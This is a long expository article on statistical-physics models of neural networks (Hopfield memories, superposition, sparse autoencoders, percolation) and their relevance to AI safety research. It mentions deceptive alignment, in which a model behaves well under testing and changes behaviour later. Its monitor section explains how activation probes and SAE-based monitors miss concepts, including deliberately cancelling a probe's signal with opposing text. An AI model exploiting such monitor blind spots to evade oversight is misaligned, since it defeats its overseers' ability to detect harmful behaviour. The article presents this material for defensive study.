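# Statistical and mathematical physics applied to AI safety: models of how neural networks represent, learn and fail

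## What does statistical physics offer to the study of neural networks?

Statistical physics explains the behaviour of large systems, such as gases and magnets, from the behaviour of their many small parts. Since the 1970s physicists have applied its methods to artificial neural networks, the kind of computing system behind present-day AI. More recently, researchers in AI safety, who work to keep AI systems from causing harm, have adopted the same methods, along with tools from information theory (the mathematics of uncertainty and signals) and dynamical systems theory (the mathematics of things that change by a rule). They want to know what a trained network represents, how training produces those representations, and when they lead to bad behaviour.

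A large network has billions of adjustable numbers, and no engineer chose any of them. A litre of air has more than 10²² molecules, but physicists can still predict its pressure, because pressure depends on averages and hardly at all on any one molecule. Researchers who apply statistical physics to neural networks hope to predict some important properties of networks in the same way.

### Networks and how they learn

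A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The neurons' outputs, called activations, change with the input, while the weights stay the same from one input to the next.

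Training starts from random weights and lowers a single number, the loss, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are on a set of examples. The usual method is gradient descent. For each weight, a computer works out how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss in that weight

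In practice, each step uses only a small random batch of examples, which makes the slopes noisy. The method is therefore called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

A language model is a network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which is a word or piece of a word). The loss for one word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A probability of 1/4 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0. Developers first train the model to reduce this loss on a huge amount of text, then train it further on chosen examples and people's ratings of its answers.

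### From many parts to a few numbers

A microscopic description of a gas lists the position and speed of every molecule, while a macroscopic description gives the gas's temperature, pressure and volume. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, Ganguli (2026) traces the modern interest in the gap between these two levels of description to Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", which treated properties such as the wetness of water as arising from interactions among molecules and absent from any single one.

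A neural network can be described microscopically by its full list of weights or macroscopically by its loss, but the loss leaves out nearly everything a safety researcher would like to know. The research organisation Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt) looks for a level of description in between. Its *Introducing PIRAMID* proposes statistical summaries that are coarse enough for a theory to handle but fine enough to show mechanism.

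Physicists connect the two levels through the Gibbs distribution. A system at temperature T does not sit in its single best state; it wanders among many, and the probability of finding it in state s is

p(s) = exp(−E(s)/T) / Z

where E(s) is the energy of the state and Z is the sum of exp(−E/T) over all states, which makes the probabilities add up to one. States of low energy are likelier. The lower the temperature, the stronger that preference.

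Entropy, S = −Σ p log p, measures how spread out the probabilities are. For W equally likely states, it is log W. Entropy matters because many higher-energy states can together be more probable than a single low-energy state. The free energy of a group of states is −T log of the group's total Gibbs weight. If the group has W states of the same energy E, this equals E − T log W. Work on neural networks mostly sets T to 1 and omits it. The system spends the most time in the group with the lowest free energy.

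Suppose one state has energy 0 and a thousand others have energy 5. At T = 1, the zero-energy state has weight 1 and the others have a combined weight of 1,000 × e⁻⁵, about 6.7, so the system spends 87% of its time in the higher-energy states. At T = 0.5, their combined weight falls to 0.045, and the system spends 96% of its time in the zero-energy state. The two weights are equal at T = 5/log 1,000, or about 0.72.

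Information theory uses the same entropy to measure uncertainty, usually in bits. The mutual information between two quantities X and Y is the entropy of X minus the entropy of X that remains once Y is known. For example, a fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. An accurate record of the toss shares one bit with it, a record that is wrong 11% of the time shares half a bit, and an unrelated number shares none. In work on neural networks, X is typically some fact about the input and Y is the network's activations.

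### A magnet worked through

The mean-field magnet is the standard first example of a phase transition, and most of the models that physicists have built for networks are elaborations of it. It has N atoms, each with a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1), and the spins tend to line up. Let m be the average spin. When m is 0 there is no magnetism, and when m is 1 or −1 every spin agrees. The simplification that gives the model its name is that each spin responds to the average of all the others, with strength J, instead of to its own few neighbours. An up spin then has energy −Jm and a down spin +Jm, and the Gibbs distribution gives the average value of a spin as

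(e^(Jm/T) − e^(−Jm/T)) / (e^(Jm/T) + e^(−Jm/T)) = tanh(Jm/T)

But the average value of a spin is what m stands for. So m must satisfy m = tanh(Jm/T).

The equation has no simple formula for its solution, but repeated substitution works. At T = 1.05J, starting from m = 0.38, the right-hand side gives 0.347, then 0.319, then 0.295, and the values shrink towards zero, the only solution. At T = 0.95J, a starting value of 0.01 grows by about 5% a step at first, then levels off at 0.379. A start from −0.01 ends at −0.379. Zero still solves the equation, but any small deviation from it grows, because tanh(Jm/T) has slope J/T at zero, which exceeds 1 exactly when T is below J.

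The free energy gives the same answer and makes the reason clearer. Per spin it is −Jm²/2 − T·s(m), where s(m) is the logarithm of the number of arrangements with average spin m, divided by N. Only one arrangement has every spin up, while a vast number have half of them up. Above T = J, the T·s(m) term outweighs the energy term, −Jm²/2, and the free energy has one minimum, at m = 0. Below T = J, the energy term outweighs the T·s(m) term near m = 0, and the minimum splits into two.

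Here m is the order parameter, the measured quantity that shows which phase the magnet is in, and temperature is the control parameter. When a small, smooth change in temperature takes m from exactly zero to a nonzero value, the magnet undergoes a phase transition. Just below the critical temperature, m is close to √(3(1 − T/J)), a power law with exponent 1/2, so a magnet 1% below that temperature has m ≈ 0.17. Ganguli also points to power laws in AI, where a network's performance improves with its size, data and computing power along similar curves. For example, if loss were proportional to C^−0.05, where C is computing power, ten times the computing power would reduce the loss by 11%.

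The kink at T = J is sharp only for an infinite number of spins; in a small magnet it is rounded. Some transitions are also discontinuous. Boiling water, for example, jumps from one density to another, much as the system with the thousand-state crowd switches sides. For a real three-dimensional magnet of this type, the mean-field shortcut correctly predicts a transition but gives the wrong exponent (the right one is about 0.33). For spins in a single row, each acting only on its neighbours, it predicts a transition that does not exist.

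### From magnets to memories

A neuron that either fires or stays quiet looks a good deal like a spin. Pei (2025), in *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks*, follows the comparison back to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts in 1943. It became a working model in 1982, when the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns and recalls them from fragments. If ξᵢ(k) is the state (+1 or −1) of neuron i in pattern k, the weight between neurons i and j is

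Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₖ ξᵢ(k) ξⱼ(k)

Neurons that tend to have the same sign in the stored patterns push each other toward the same sign. The neurons update one at a time, each taking the sign of its weighted input. Each update lowers the energy −½ Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ or leaves it unchanged, where sᵢ is the state of neuron i and Jᵢⱼ is the weight between neurons i and j. The network therefore settles into a local minimum of the energy. Ideally, this minimum is the stored pattern closest to the fragment the network started from.

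The network recalls patterns well until it stores too many. When it is recalling one pattern, the others add random interference. For P patterns in a network of N neurons, this interference has a typical size of √(P/N), against a signal of size 1. As Pei recounts, Daniel Amit and colleagues found that recall collapses at about P = 0.138N, or 138 patterns for a thousand neurons. At that load, the interference flips fewer than four neurons in a thousand on the first step. But each wrong neuron adds to the interference on the rest, and beyond the threshold errors keep causing more errors. This collapse is a phase transition whose order parameter is the overlap between the network's state and the stored pattern.

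The calculation came from the theory of spin glasses, magnets whose couplings have random signs, so that no arrangement of spins can satisfy all of them. To average log Z over the randomness, physicists use the replica method. They compute the average of Zⁿ for n identical copies of the system, then take n to zero in the identity ⟨log Z⟩ = lim (⟨Zⁿ⟩ − 1)/n. Giorgio Parisi found how to do this correctly for spin glasses and shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics.

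In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner reversed Hopfield's problem by holding the patterns fixed and varying the weights. She considered one neuron with N weights and P random input patterns, each with a randomly chosen correct answer, yes or no. Every pattern rules out the weights that get it wrong. Gardner calculated the logarithm of the volume of the remaining weights, which is an entropy, and found that the volume shrinks to zero at P = 2N. Thomas Cover had derived the same number geometrically in 1965. Gardner's method also shows that the capacity drops from 2N to about 0.52N if the neuron's weighted sum must fall on the correct side of zero by a margin as large as its own typical spread. Later physicists who studied learning mostly followed her in asking how many settings of the weights solve a task before asking which one training finds.

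In 1985, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues built the Boltzmann machine, a network whose neurons switch at random according to a Gibbs distribution. Training adjusts the network's weights until its typical states resemble the data. Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *They trained artificial neural networks using physics*, 2024).

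### The dictionary, and where it is loose

Hopfield's and Gardner's work gives two translations between physics and networks, and it is easy to run them together.

| | Magnet | Hopfield's memory | Training a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | spins | states of the neurons | weights |
| What stays fixed | couplings | weights | training data |
| Energy | energy of the spins | energy of the neurons' states | loss |
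| Source of randomness | heat | random switching of neurons | random batches of examples |
| Order parameter | average spin m | overlap with a stored pattern | no agreed choice |

Pei's own table pairs spins with neurons and total energy with the loss, taking one entry from each translation. These entries don't match, because the loss is a function of the weights, and training adjusts the weights rather than the neurons' momentary states. Most of the work relevant to safety uses the translation in the last column.

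One version of that column is exact. In Bayesian statistics one starts with a prior φ(w), a probability for each setting w of the weights before any data, and updates it on n examples. The result is the posterior, which Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, write in a form proportional to

φ(w) · exp(−n ℓₙ(w))

where ℓₙ is the average loss on the examples. This is a Gibbs distribution with the loss as energy and 1/n as temperature, so that more data acts like cooling. It follows directly from the fact that the loss is minus the logarithm of a probability.

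The approximate step is the claim that SGD leaves a network with weights typical of this distribution. There is some reason to expect a resemblance, because gradient descent settles into a Gibbs distribution if it runs long enough with noise of a suitable strength, equal in all directions, added at each step, and Pei notes that the noise from random batches resembles the thermal noise that moves a particle. But batch noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and large models are not trained long enough for their weights to become independent of their starting values. Jesse Hoogland, a co-founder of the safety research group Timaeus, acknowledges this gap in a talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), explaining that his group derives predictions for an idealised Bayesian learner and then checks by experiment whether they hold for networks trained with SGD.

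The solved cases are also much simpler than the networks people use. Pei writes that physicists can connect only simplified networks with spin glasses, and compares this to a difficulty within physics, where the model in which every spin interacts with every other has been fully solved but the model in which only neighbouring spins interact has not. Pei also finds no order parameter in general use for neural networks. This gap, the empty cell in the table, may be more serious for safety, because without an order parameter researchers cannot tell which phase a network is in.

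The borrowed methods have still explained some things. One old worry was that gradient descent would get stuck in a valley where the loss was still high. Ganguli's answer, which comes from physics, is that every direction must lead upwards from the bottom of a valley, and with a billion directions this is extremely unlikely unless the loss is already near its minimum. At higher losses, training mostly encounters saddle points, which always have a direction that leads down.

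A second case is double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data falls, rises to a peak where the number of parameters about equals the number of training examples, and then falls again. Statisticians used to expect the error to keep rising. Pei compares the peak to the spike in a material's specific heat at a phase transition. At the peak, the model has barely enough freedom to fit every example, including the noise, and can do so only with extreme weights. Beyond the peak, many settings of the weights fit, and training tends to find a less extreme one. Replica and related calculations reproduce the whole curve in simple models.

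### Why safety researchers took this up

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues observe that two networks can perform equally well on the training data yet compute their answers in essentially different ways. They conclude that standard testing cannot give assurance about widely deployed, generally capable systems.

A network with two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose it predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂, where a and b are the weights, and the right answer is always x₁. If x₁ and x₂ are equal throughout the data, the mean squared error is (a + b − 1)² times the average of x₁², which is zero whenever a + b = 1. The network with weights (1, 0) uses the right input and the one with weights (0, 1) uses the wrong one, but no test on data from the same source can tell them apart. On an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. The problem is more worrying if x₁ is whether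 a statement is true and x₂ is whether the person rating it will believe it.

The data do not single out one solution, which is called underspecification. Which of the equally good solutions training reaches must then depend on something besides the loss, such as the volume each kind of solution occupies in the space of possible weights. A free energy accounts for this volume as well as the energy, which is the main reason statistical physics looked promising.

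Hoogland distinguishes two ways models can differ that people often confuse. Two models with the same loss can behave differently on the training data, because the loss is only an average. Models can also behave identically on all the training data but differently in use. The extreme case of the second is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing because that serves some other aim, and stops when circumstances change. He adds that nearly all current methods for making models behave well change the training data, which affects internal structure only indirectly.

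Better tests can resolve this ambiguity if someone has already thought of the two inputs that might differ. In the two-weight example, a single case with x₁ ≠ x₂ is enough. Tests are less useful for a system that will meet situations nobody listed, and even less so for a model that can distinguish a test from real use. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues address two objections to seeking a structural understanding of models: that safety may not need it and that it may be out of reach. They answer partly by arguing that shallow empirical knowledge did not suffice for long with earlier powerful and dangerous technologies.

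Hoogland's example is the steam engine. In 1817 a boiler exploded on a steam packet at Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Thermodynamics explained what engines do only decades later. I think the story is evidence both for and against needing a theory, because the valves and tests didn't require thermodynamics.

 

The size of the gap in real models remains an empirical question. Hoogland himself says that different architectures trained on the same data often learn very similar representations. To the extent that this holds, underspecification is less dangerous than the two-weight example suggests.

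### Who works on it

By July 2026, Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS) had launched PIRAMID, an internal research division for this work. Dmitry Vaintrob leads its team on learning theory. Andrew Mack leads the team on interpretability tools, which are methods that use a network's weights and activations to work out what it computes. Ari Brill leads the team that builds artificial datasets with a known structure, on which the other teams can check their theories and tools. Its funding has come from the UK AI Security Institute, the Long-Term Future Fund and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

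Timaeus applies singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many settings of the weights do the same thing. Its leaders and researchers have since joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team in a new nonprofit, Resolution, which also covers approaches with no link to physics. Resolution began in June 2026 as Sequent, and *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* explains that it changed its name because a formal verification startup was already called Sequent. Its funding is on a new scale for this kind of theory. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is outright and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs.

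Simplex studies whether neural networks represent the beliefs an ideal observer would have about the process that generates the networks' data. Its founders, Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, came from experimental neuroscience and physics respectively. The Astera Institute supports Simplex and describes it as the institute's largest effort towards a science of intelligence that would make AI safer.

Much of the underlying theory comes from universities, where safety is often not the main motive. A list of new preprints from Harvard's Kempner Institute (2026) includes work by Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan on disordered systems and machine learning. Both spoke at PrincInt's April 2026 workshop on statistical physics and AI safety, as did Haim Sompolinsky of Harvard and the Hebrew University, Zohar Ringel of the Hebrew University, and Daniel Kunin and Jamie Simon of Berkeley. In London, Principia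 advertised fellowships in early 2026 for work with Andrew Saxe on theories of learning relevant to safety. Physicists and AI safety researchers are still learning about each other's work. In its summary of the workshop, PrincInt reports that many participants knew only part of the research on AI safety, and that some talks covered only physics methods and others only applications.

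## How can a network represent more concepts than it has neurons?

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Toy Models of Superposition* that few neurons in language models match a single concept, so the simplest way to read a network, labelling each neuron with one concept, rarely works for these models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that fires for pictures of both cats and cars.

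Elhage and colleagues proposed an explanation called superposition, in which a feature, such as whether a text is in French, corresponds to a direction in activation space that need not line up with any neuron. The activation space of a layer with d neurons has d dimensions, so at most d directions can be at right angles to each other. If the directions only need to be nearly at right angles, the layer can represent many more than d features, but with some confusion between them.

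### The toy model

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, invented data whose features they did know. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent (zero) most of the time. With probability p it is present, and its strength is then a random number between 0 and 1. The model squeezes the n numbers into d and tries to rebuild them:

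h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction Wᵢ that the model gives to feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h extends along each of these directions. The bias b contains one learned constant for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², averaged over inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, training gives the d most important features perpendicular directions and drops the rest. The loss then has roughly two parts. The first, Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)², falls as the model represents more features. The second, Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)², grows as directions overlap, and in a linear model this growth always cancels the gain from an extra feature. The ReLU changes this balance because, when only one feature is present, any other feature whose direction points away from it gets a negative reading, which the ReLU correctly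 sets to zero.

The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. Suppose the model represents them in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂, with zero bias. If only one feature is present, the model reconstructs both values perfectly. If both are present, it outputs their difference for the larger and zero for the smaller, so each output is off by the smaller value. The average square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 1/6. Both features are present with probability p², so the expected squared error, summed over both features, is p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

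Alternatively, the model can keep one feature perfectly and always guess the mean, p/2, for the other. The error is then the variance of the dropped feature, p/3 − p²/4. Overlap wins when

p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, that is, when p < 4/7

At p = 0.1, the error is 0.003 with overlap and 0.031 with a feature dropped, so overlap is better by a factor of nine. At p = 0.9, the errors are 0.27 and 0.10, so dropping a feature is better. Tuning the bias would raise the crossover somewhat above 4/7, because a small positive bias reduces the error of the overlapping solution, while the solution that drops a feature is already optimal.

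Elhage and colleagues drew a phase diagram for this case by varying p and the importance of the second feature. In its three regions, the model drops the second feature, drops the first, or stores both as an opposite pair. With the zero-bias errors above, the opposite pair has the lowest loss at p = 0.1 unless one feature is more than about 17 times as important as the other. At a boundary, the loss curves of two arrangements cross, so the best arrangement changes discontinuously, as in boiling. Elhage and colleagues found similar boundaries for three features in two dimensions.

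With more features, the arrangements become regular shapes. In a model with 400 identical features and 30 dimensions, the features formed small groups, with each group at right angles to the others. Elhage and colleagues measured each feature's share of a dimension as |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)², where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. As they made the features rarer, the shares clustered at a few fractions.

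| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Share of a dimension per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes solve the Thomson problem from physics, which asks where mutually repelling charges settle on a sphere. The problems are similar because, if all the represented features have directions of equal length, the only thing left to minimise is a sum of repulsions between pairs. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature of a pentagon rarer, the shape first bent smoothly. When that feature was about two and a half times rarer than the rest, the shape changed abruptly into two opposite pairs that left it out. Gradient descent often got stuck in the wrong shape, which later made the model a test case for measuring the geometry of the loss.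 Elhage and colleagues suspected that the shapes were partly peculiar to the toy model.

### Room in many dimensions

Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Their overlap (the cosine of the angle between them) is a sum of d small terms of random sign, where d is the number of dimensions. These terms mostly cancel, leaving a typical overlap of size 1/√d. For vectors whose entries are random signs, the chance of an overlap larger than ε is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2), so about exp(dε²/4) of them can coexist with every overlap below ε. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this is about 70 billion directions, with every pair within six degrees of perpendicular.

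But small overlaps add up, because the reading for feature i is its true strength plus a contribution xⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ) from every other feature j that is present. If k features are present with strengths near 1, the interference is typically about √(k/d). Unlike in Hopfield's memory, where every stored pattern interfered, only the features present in the current input interfere here, so the total number of features can be very large as long as few appear together.

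Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, gives conditions under which exact recovery is possible. If at most k of n numbers are nonzero, on the order of k·log(n/k) random linear measurements are enough to recover all n numbers. For a million features with 50 present, k·log(n/k) is about 500. The guarantee assumes that the directions are known and suitably spread out, and that the decoder searches for the sparsest explanation of the measurements.

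A network layer reads its input with one linear step and a simple nonlinear function, so it cannot run such a search. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts the theory by type of decoder. A single linear map that recovers every combination of k features needs a width of nearly k², or about 2,500 in the example. In the two-feature case, any linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained, while the ReLU decoder leaves a fraction that shrinks to zero as p does. The number of features that fit in a network thus depends on the decoder.

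Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the toy model at a larger scale, with n = 10,000 equally frequent features, of which k = 50 were present on average. In narrow models the features split into two groups, one with directions of ordinary length and one with directions of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished them. Dropping a feature adds the same error at any width, whereas the error from interference when it is represented falls as the width grows. The two errors balance at a width of order k·log(n/k), the same expression as in compressed sensing. Above that width the model represents every feature.

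The fraction of features represented rises smoothly to 1 and stays there, so Guo and colleagues use it as an order parameter for a continuous phase transition. Researchers cannot readily measure this fraction in a trained language model because they would have to know the features in advance. When features differ in frequency, the rarest are the last to get a direction, which is a concern for anyone looking for a dangerous concept that seldom appears in the training data.

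### Width, loss and computation

If interference causes part of a network's loss, wider networks should have less of it. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) tested this first in the toy model, using weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights, to control the amount of overlap. With little overlap, the loss came from the features the model had dropped, and it followed a power law in width only if the feature frequencies also followed a power law. With strong overlap, the loss fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the width, for a wide range of frequency distributions, because squared overlaps between well-spread directions are about 1/d.

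Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that produces the model's output. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the model's width. After they subtracted a constant for the loss that width cannot remove, the remaining loss fell as d to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, implied an exponent of −0.88 ± 0.06. With an exponent of −0.91, doubling the width removes 47% of the reducible loss, while theory predicts 50%.

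The agreement is good, but wide models are usually deep as well, and Liu and colleagues could not separate the two effects in real models. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, added a term for depth, also with an exponent of 1. They call the width and depth evidence from Pythia "less strongly conclusive" than their evidence on training time, and find better support in Chinchilla. Their main fits fix the exponents at the predicted values. This shows that the theory is compatible with the data, but it is a weaker test than estimating the exponents, although they say free exponents also fit well. The more common view attributes scaling laws to power laws in the data. The tokens in the output matrix are also a special case, because their number is known to exceed the width. Overlap among them doesn't show how a model stores abstract concepts in its middle layers.

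Networks must also compute new features from old ones, which takes far more neurons than storing features does. Dmitry Vaintrob and two colleagues introduced a standard test problem, which is to compute the logical AND of many pairs of features at once. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows how a single layer can compute many more of these ANDs than it has neurons, with both inputs and outputs in superposition.

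Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, used a counting argument to prove an upper limit on the number of such ANDs a network can compute. Specifying an arbitrary list of F ANDs takes on the order of F log F bits. A network of width d with a fixed number of layers has on the order of d² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, d² must be at least of order F log F, so the network can compute at most about d²/log d ANDs. The limit holds even if the network is allowed some errors.

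For d = 10,000, this limit is about 11 million, up to a constant, compared with the 70 billion directions available for storage. Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to the limit when only a few features are present at a time. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) contrasts their method, which applies a threshold after every stage, with the 2024 construction, which passes on approximate values and corrects the errors in separate layers. The 2024 proof covers circuits only up to a width of about d^1.5, or a million for d = 10,000. The upper limit is mildly encouraging for safety, because the number of features an auditor might need to check grows no faster than the number of weights.

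### Unmixing the features

If activations are sums of a few overlapping directions, a researcher should be able to work backwards from many activations to the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this. It is a small second network, trained on the activations h of the first:

f = ReLU(Eh + c)

ĥ = Df

The columns of D are a dictionary of unit-length directions, usually many times more numerous than the neurons. E and c are the weights and bias that determine how strongly each direction is active. Training minimises |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ fᵢ, where the second term penalises activity and so pushes most of the strengths fᵢ to zero. Unlike compressed sensing, the method has to learn the directions as well as the strengths.

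SAEs have produced many entries that people can interpret. Adler and Shavit cite Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, in which researchers found about twelve million features and thought the full number was probably orders of magnitude higher. Changing some SAE entries also changes the model's behaviour. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. SAEs can find interpretable entries without superposition, and polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for all its features, for example when the features are perpendicular to each other but lie at an angle to the neurons.

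An SAE can also score well without having found the network's own features. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues kept SAEs' directions close to their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. This is strong evidence against relying on those evaluations, although trained SAEs may still be better in ways those evaluations don't measure.

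Another known fault that Shi and colleagues list is feature splitting, in which the SAE divides one of the network's features among several entries. The penalty can cause this. Suppose a network represents "mathematics" by a direction u, and adds a perpendicular direction v for algebra or w for geometry. An SAE with entries u, v and w reconstructs an algebra text with two active entries of strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with only the entries (u + v)/√2 and (u + w)/√2 reconstructs it just as well with one active entry of strength √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, which has no separate entry for mathematics. This would often happen with data in which concepts nest inside one another.

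Another listed fault is that SAEs fail to reconstruct part of the activations, often called dark matter. Even if the superposition picture is right, this error need not be random noise, because the sparsity penalty gives it structure even in ideal conditions. For a single feature of strength s, the SAE chooses the value f that minimizes (s − f)² + λf. The minimum is at f = s − λ/2, so the error points along the feature's direction and has length λ/2. If s is below λ/2, the SAE leaves the feature out entirely. Designs that cap the number of active entries avoid the shrinkage but still lose the weakest features. Structure in the errors is therefore a fault in the tool and only sometimes a sign that the network has a different kind of feature.

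Multi-dimensional features are a more serious challenge to the picture. Engels and colleagues, as Bereska and Gavves report, define a feature as irreducible if it is neither a combination of independent parts nor a mixture of parts that never occur together. A compass heading that a network stores as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), would qualify, and no single direction represents it. The two coordinates are not independent, because each determines the other up to sign, and turning right is a rotation that involves both.

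An SAE could still cover such a circle with dictionary entries, each of which would look like a sensible feature, such as "north-east". With eight evenly spaced entries and one active at a time, the error halfway between two of them is sin(22.5°), or 38% of the activation's length. With 24 entries it is 13%. So a single two-dimensional feature can produce both splitting and structured errors, and a larger dictionary improves the reconstruction but makes the circle harder to recognise, because it is split among more entries. Barez and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 and 2026 that found evidence of multidimensional features or nonlinear representations. They conclude that treating features as single directions is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

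### What this means for a monitor

A monitor of this kind is usually a probe, which measures how far the activations extend along one direction and raises an alarm when that value exceeds a threshold. Developers can train a probe on labelled examples without an SAE, and Shi and colleagues find that such methods support useful detection in particular settings. Superposition still limits the probe's accuracy.

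In a layer with 4,096 dimensions and 100 features present at a time, each with a strength of about 1 and a random direction, the interference in the probe's reading has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. If the dangerous concept also has strength 1 and the threshold is 0.5, interference alone sets off the alarm for about 690 tokens in every million. If the concept appears once in a million tokens, nearly every alarm is false. Raising the threshold to 0.78 reduces the false alarms to 0.3 per million, but the monitor then misses 8% of the real cases, and many more if the concept is weakly present.

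Real interference is also less random than this. In the toy model, features that tended to occur together got perpendicular directions where there was room and neighbouring ones where there was not. Features that never occurred together got opposite directions. A probe for making a nerve agent might therefore react to ordinary pesticide chemistry, exactly where telling the two apart matters most. Opposite directions are worse, because someone could deliberately cancel the signal by adding text that activates the opposing feature. In the two-feature example, h is zero when both features are present at equal strength, so no probe can recover either feature from h. The network's later layers can't either, which limits the danger unless the network also carries the concept somewhere else.

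Barez and colleagues discuss a known direction in language models that makes them more or less likely to refuse a request. Researchers can steer refusal with this direction, but that doesn't show that it is the only or complete representation of refusal. The same is true of a direction that represents deception or a biological weapon. If a monitor on such a direction raises an alarm, that is some evidence that the concept is present, but the lack of an alarm is much weaker evidence that it is absent.

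Monitors built on SAEs also inherit the SAE's faults. A monitor that reads an entry labelled "explosives" may miss a subtype that training assigned to another entry, or a mention too faint for the SAE to detect. A small model used to monitor a larger one may have no direction for the concept at all. Guo and colleagues cite work from 2026 that trained narrow models to imitate a language model, found a floor in their loss and attributed it to discarded features. Developers can check for most of these failures by testing a monitor on rare subtypes, faint mentions, harmless text from the same subject and text written to cancel the signal.

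## What does the shape of the data say about the features a network learns?

Researchers chose the features in the toy model of superposition, but a language model learns its features from the structure of its training data. Several groups have therefore built mathematical models of data, hoping to predict which features a network needs before examining it.

Learnable data must have some structure, because a task without any would take impossibly many examples. To learn an arbitrary continuous function of d inputs to within an error ε everywhere, a learner needs samples roughly ε apart in every direction, or about (1/ε)^d samples. For ε = 0.1, that is 10 samples for one input and 10 billion for ten. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) applies this reasoning to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs with an effective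 dimension of about 50. A generic task of that dimension would need more than 10²⁰ examples, but networks learn ImageNet well from about 10 million.

### A lattice filled at random

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives a structure for the data from two assumptions. The first is that the right behaviour depends on context. A language model may have to write Python, compose a sonnet or play chess, and these tasks have little in common. The second is that the format of the input is unrelated to the structure of the world, so the pattern of contexts looks random to the learner.

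If the space of possible inputs has d independent directions and each coordinate is rounded to a grid, every possible input is a site on a d-dimensional lattice. Each site x has a local rule fₓ that gives the right output there. Brill draws a bond between neighbouring sites i and j if their rules fᵢ and fⱼ agree at both sites. Sites joined by a chain of bonds form a cluster, and a learner can generalise from some sites in a cluster to the rest. The learner has to memorise any site that has no bonds.

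Because the pattern looks random, Brill fills the lattice at random with probability p. This makes the dataset a standard object of percolation theory, the study of clusters on randomly filled lattices. Filling the sites and filling the bonds give almost identical behavior in high dimensions, and the calculations below use sites.

A random path in many dimensions hardly ever crosses itself, so the clusters have almost no loops. Physicists therefore replace the lattice with an infinite tree, the Bethe lattice, in which every site has z neighbours. A site on a d-dimensional grid has 2d neighbours, so z = 2d. Someone who walks outward through a cluster and reaches a new site finds z − 1 further neighbours, each filled with probability p. On average (z − 1)p of them lead onward. If this number is below 1, the cluster dies out, and if it is above 1, the cluster can grow forever. The threshold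 is therefore

p_c = 1/(z − 1)

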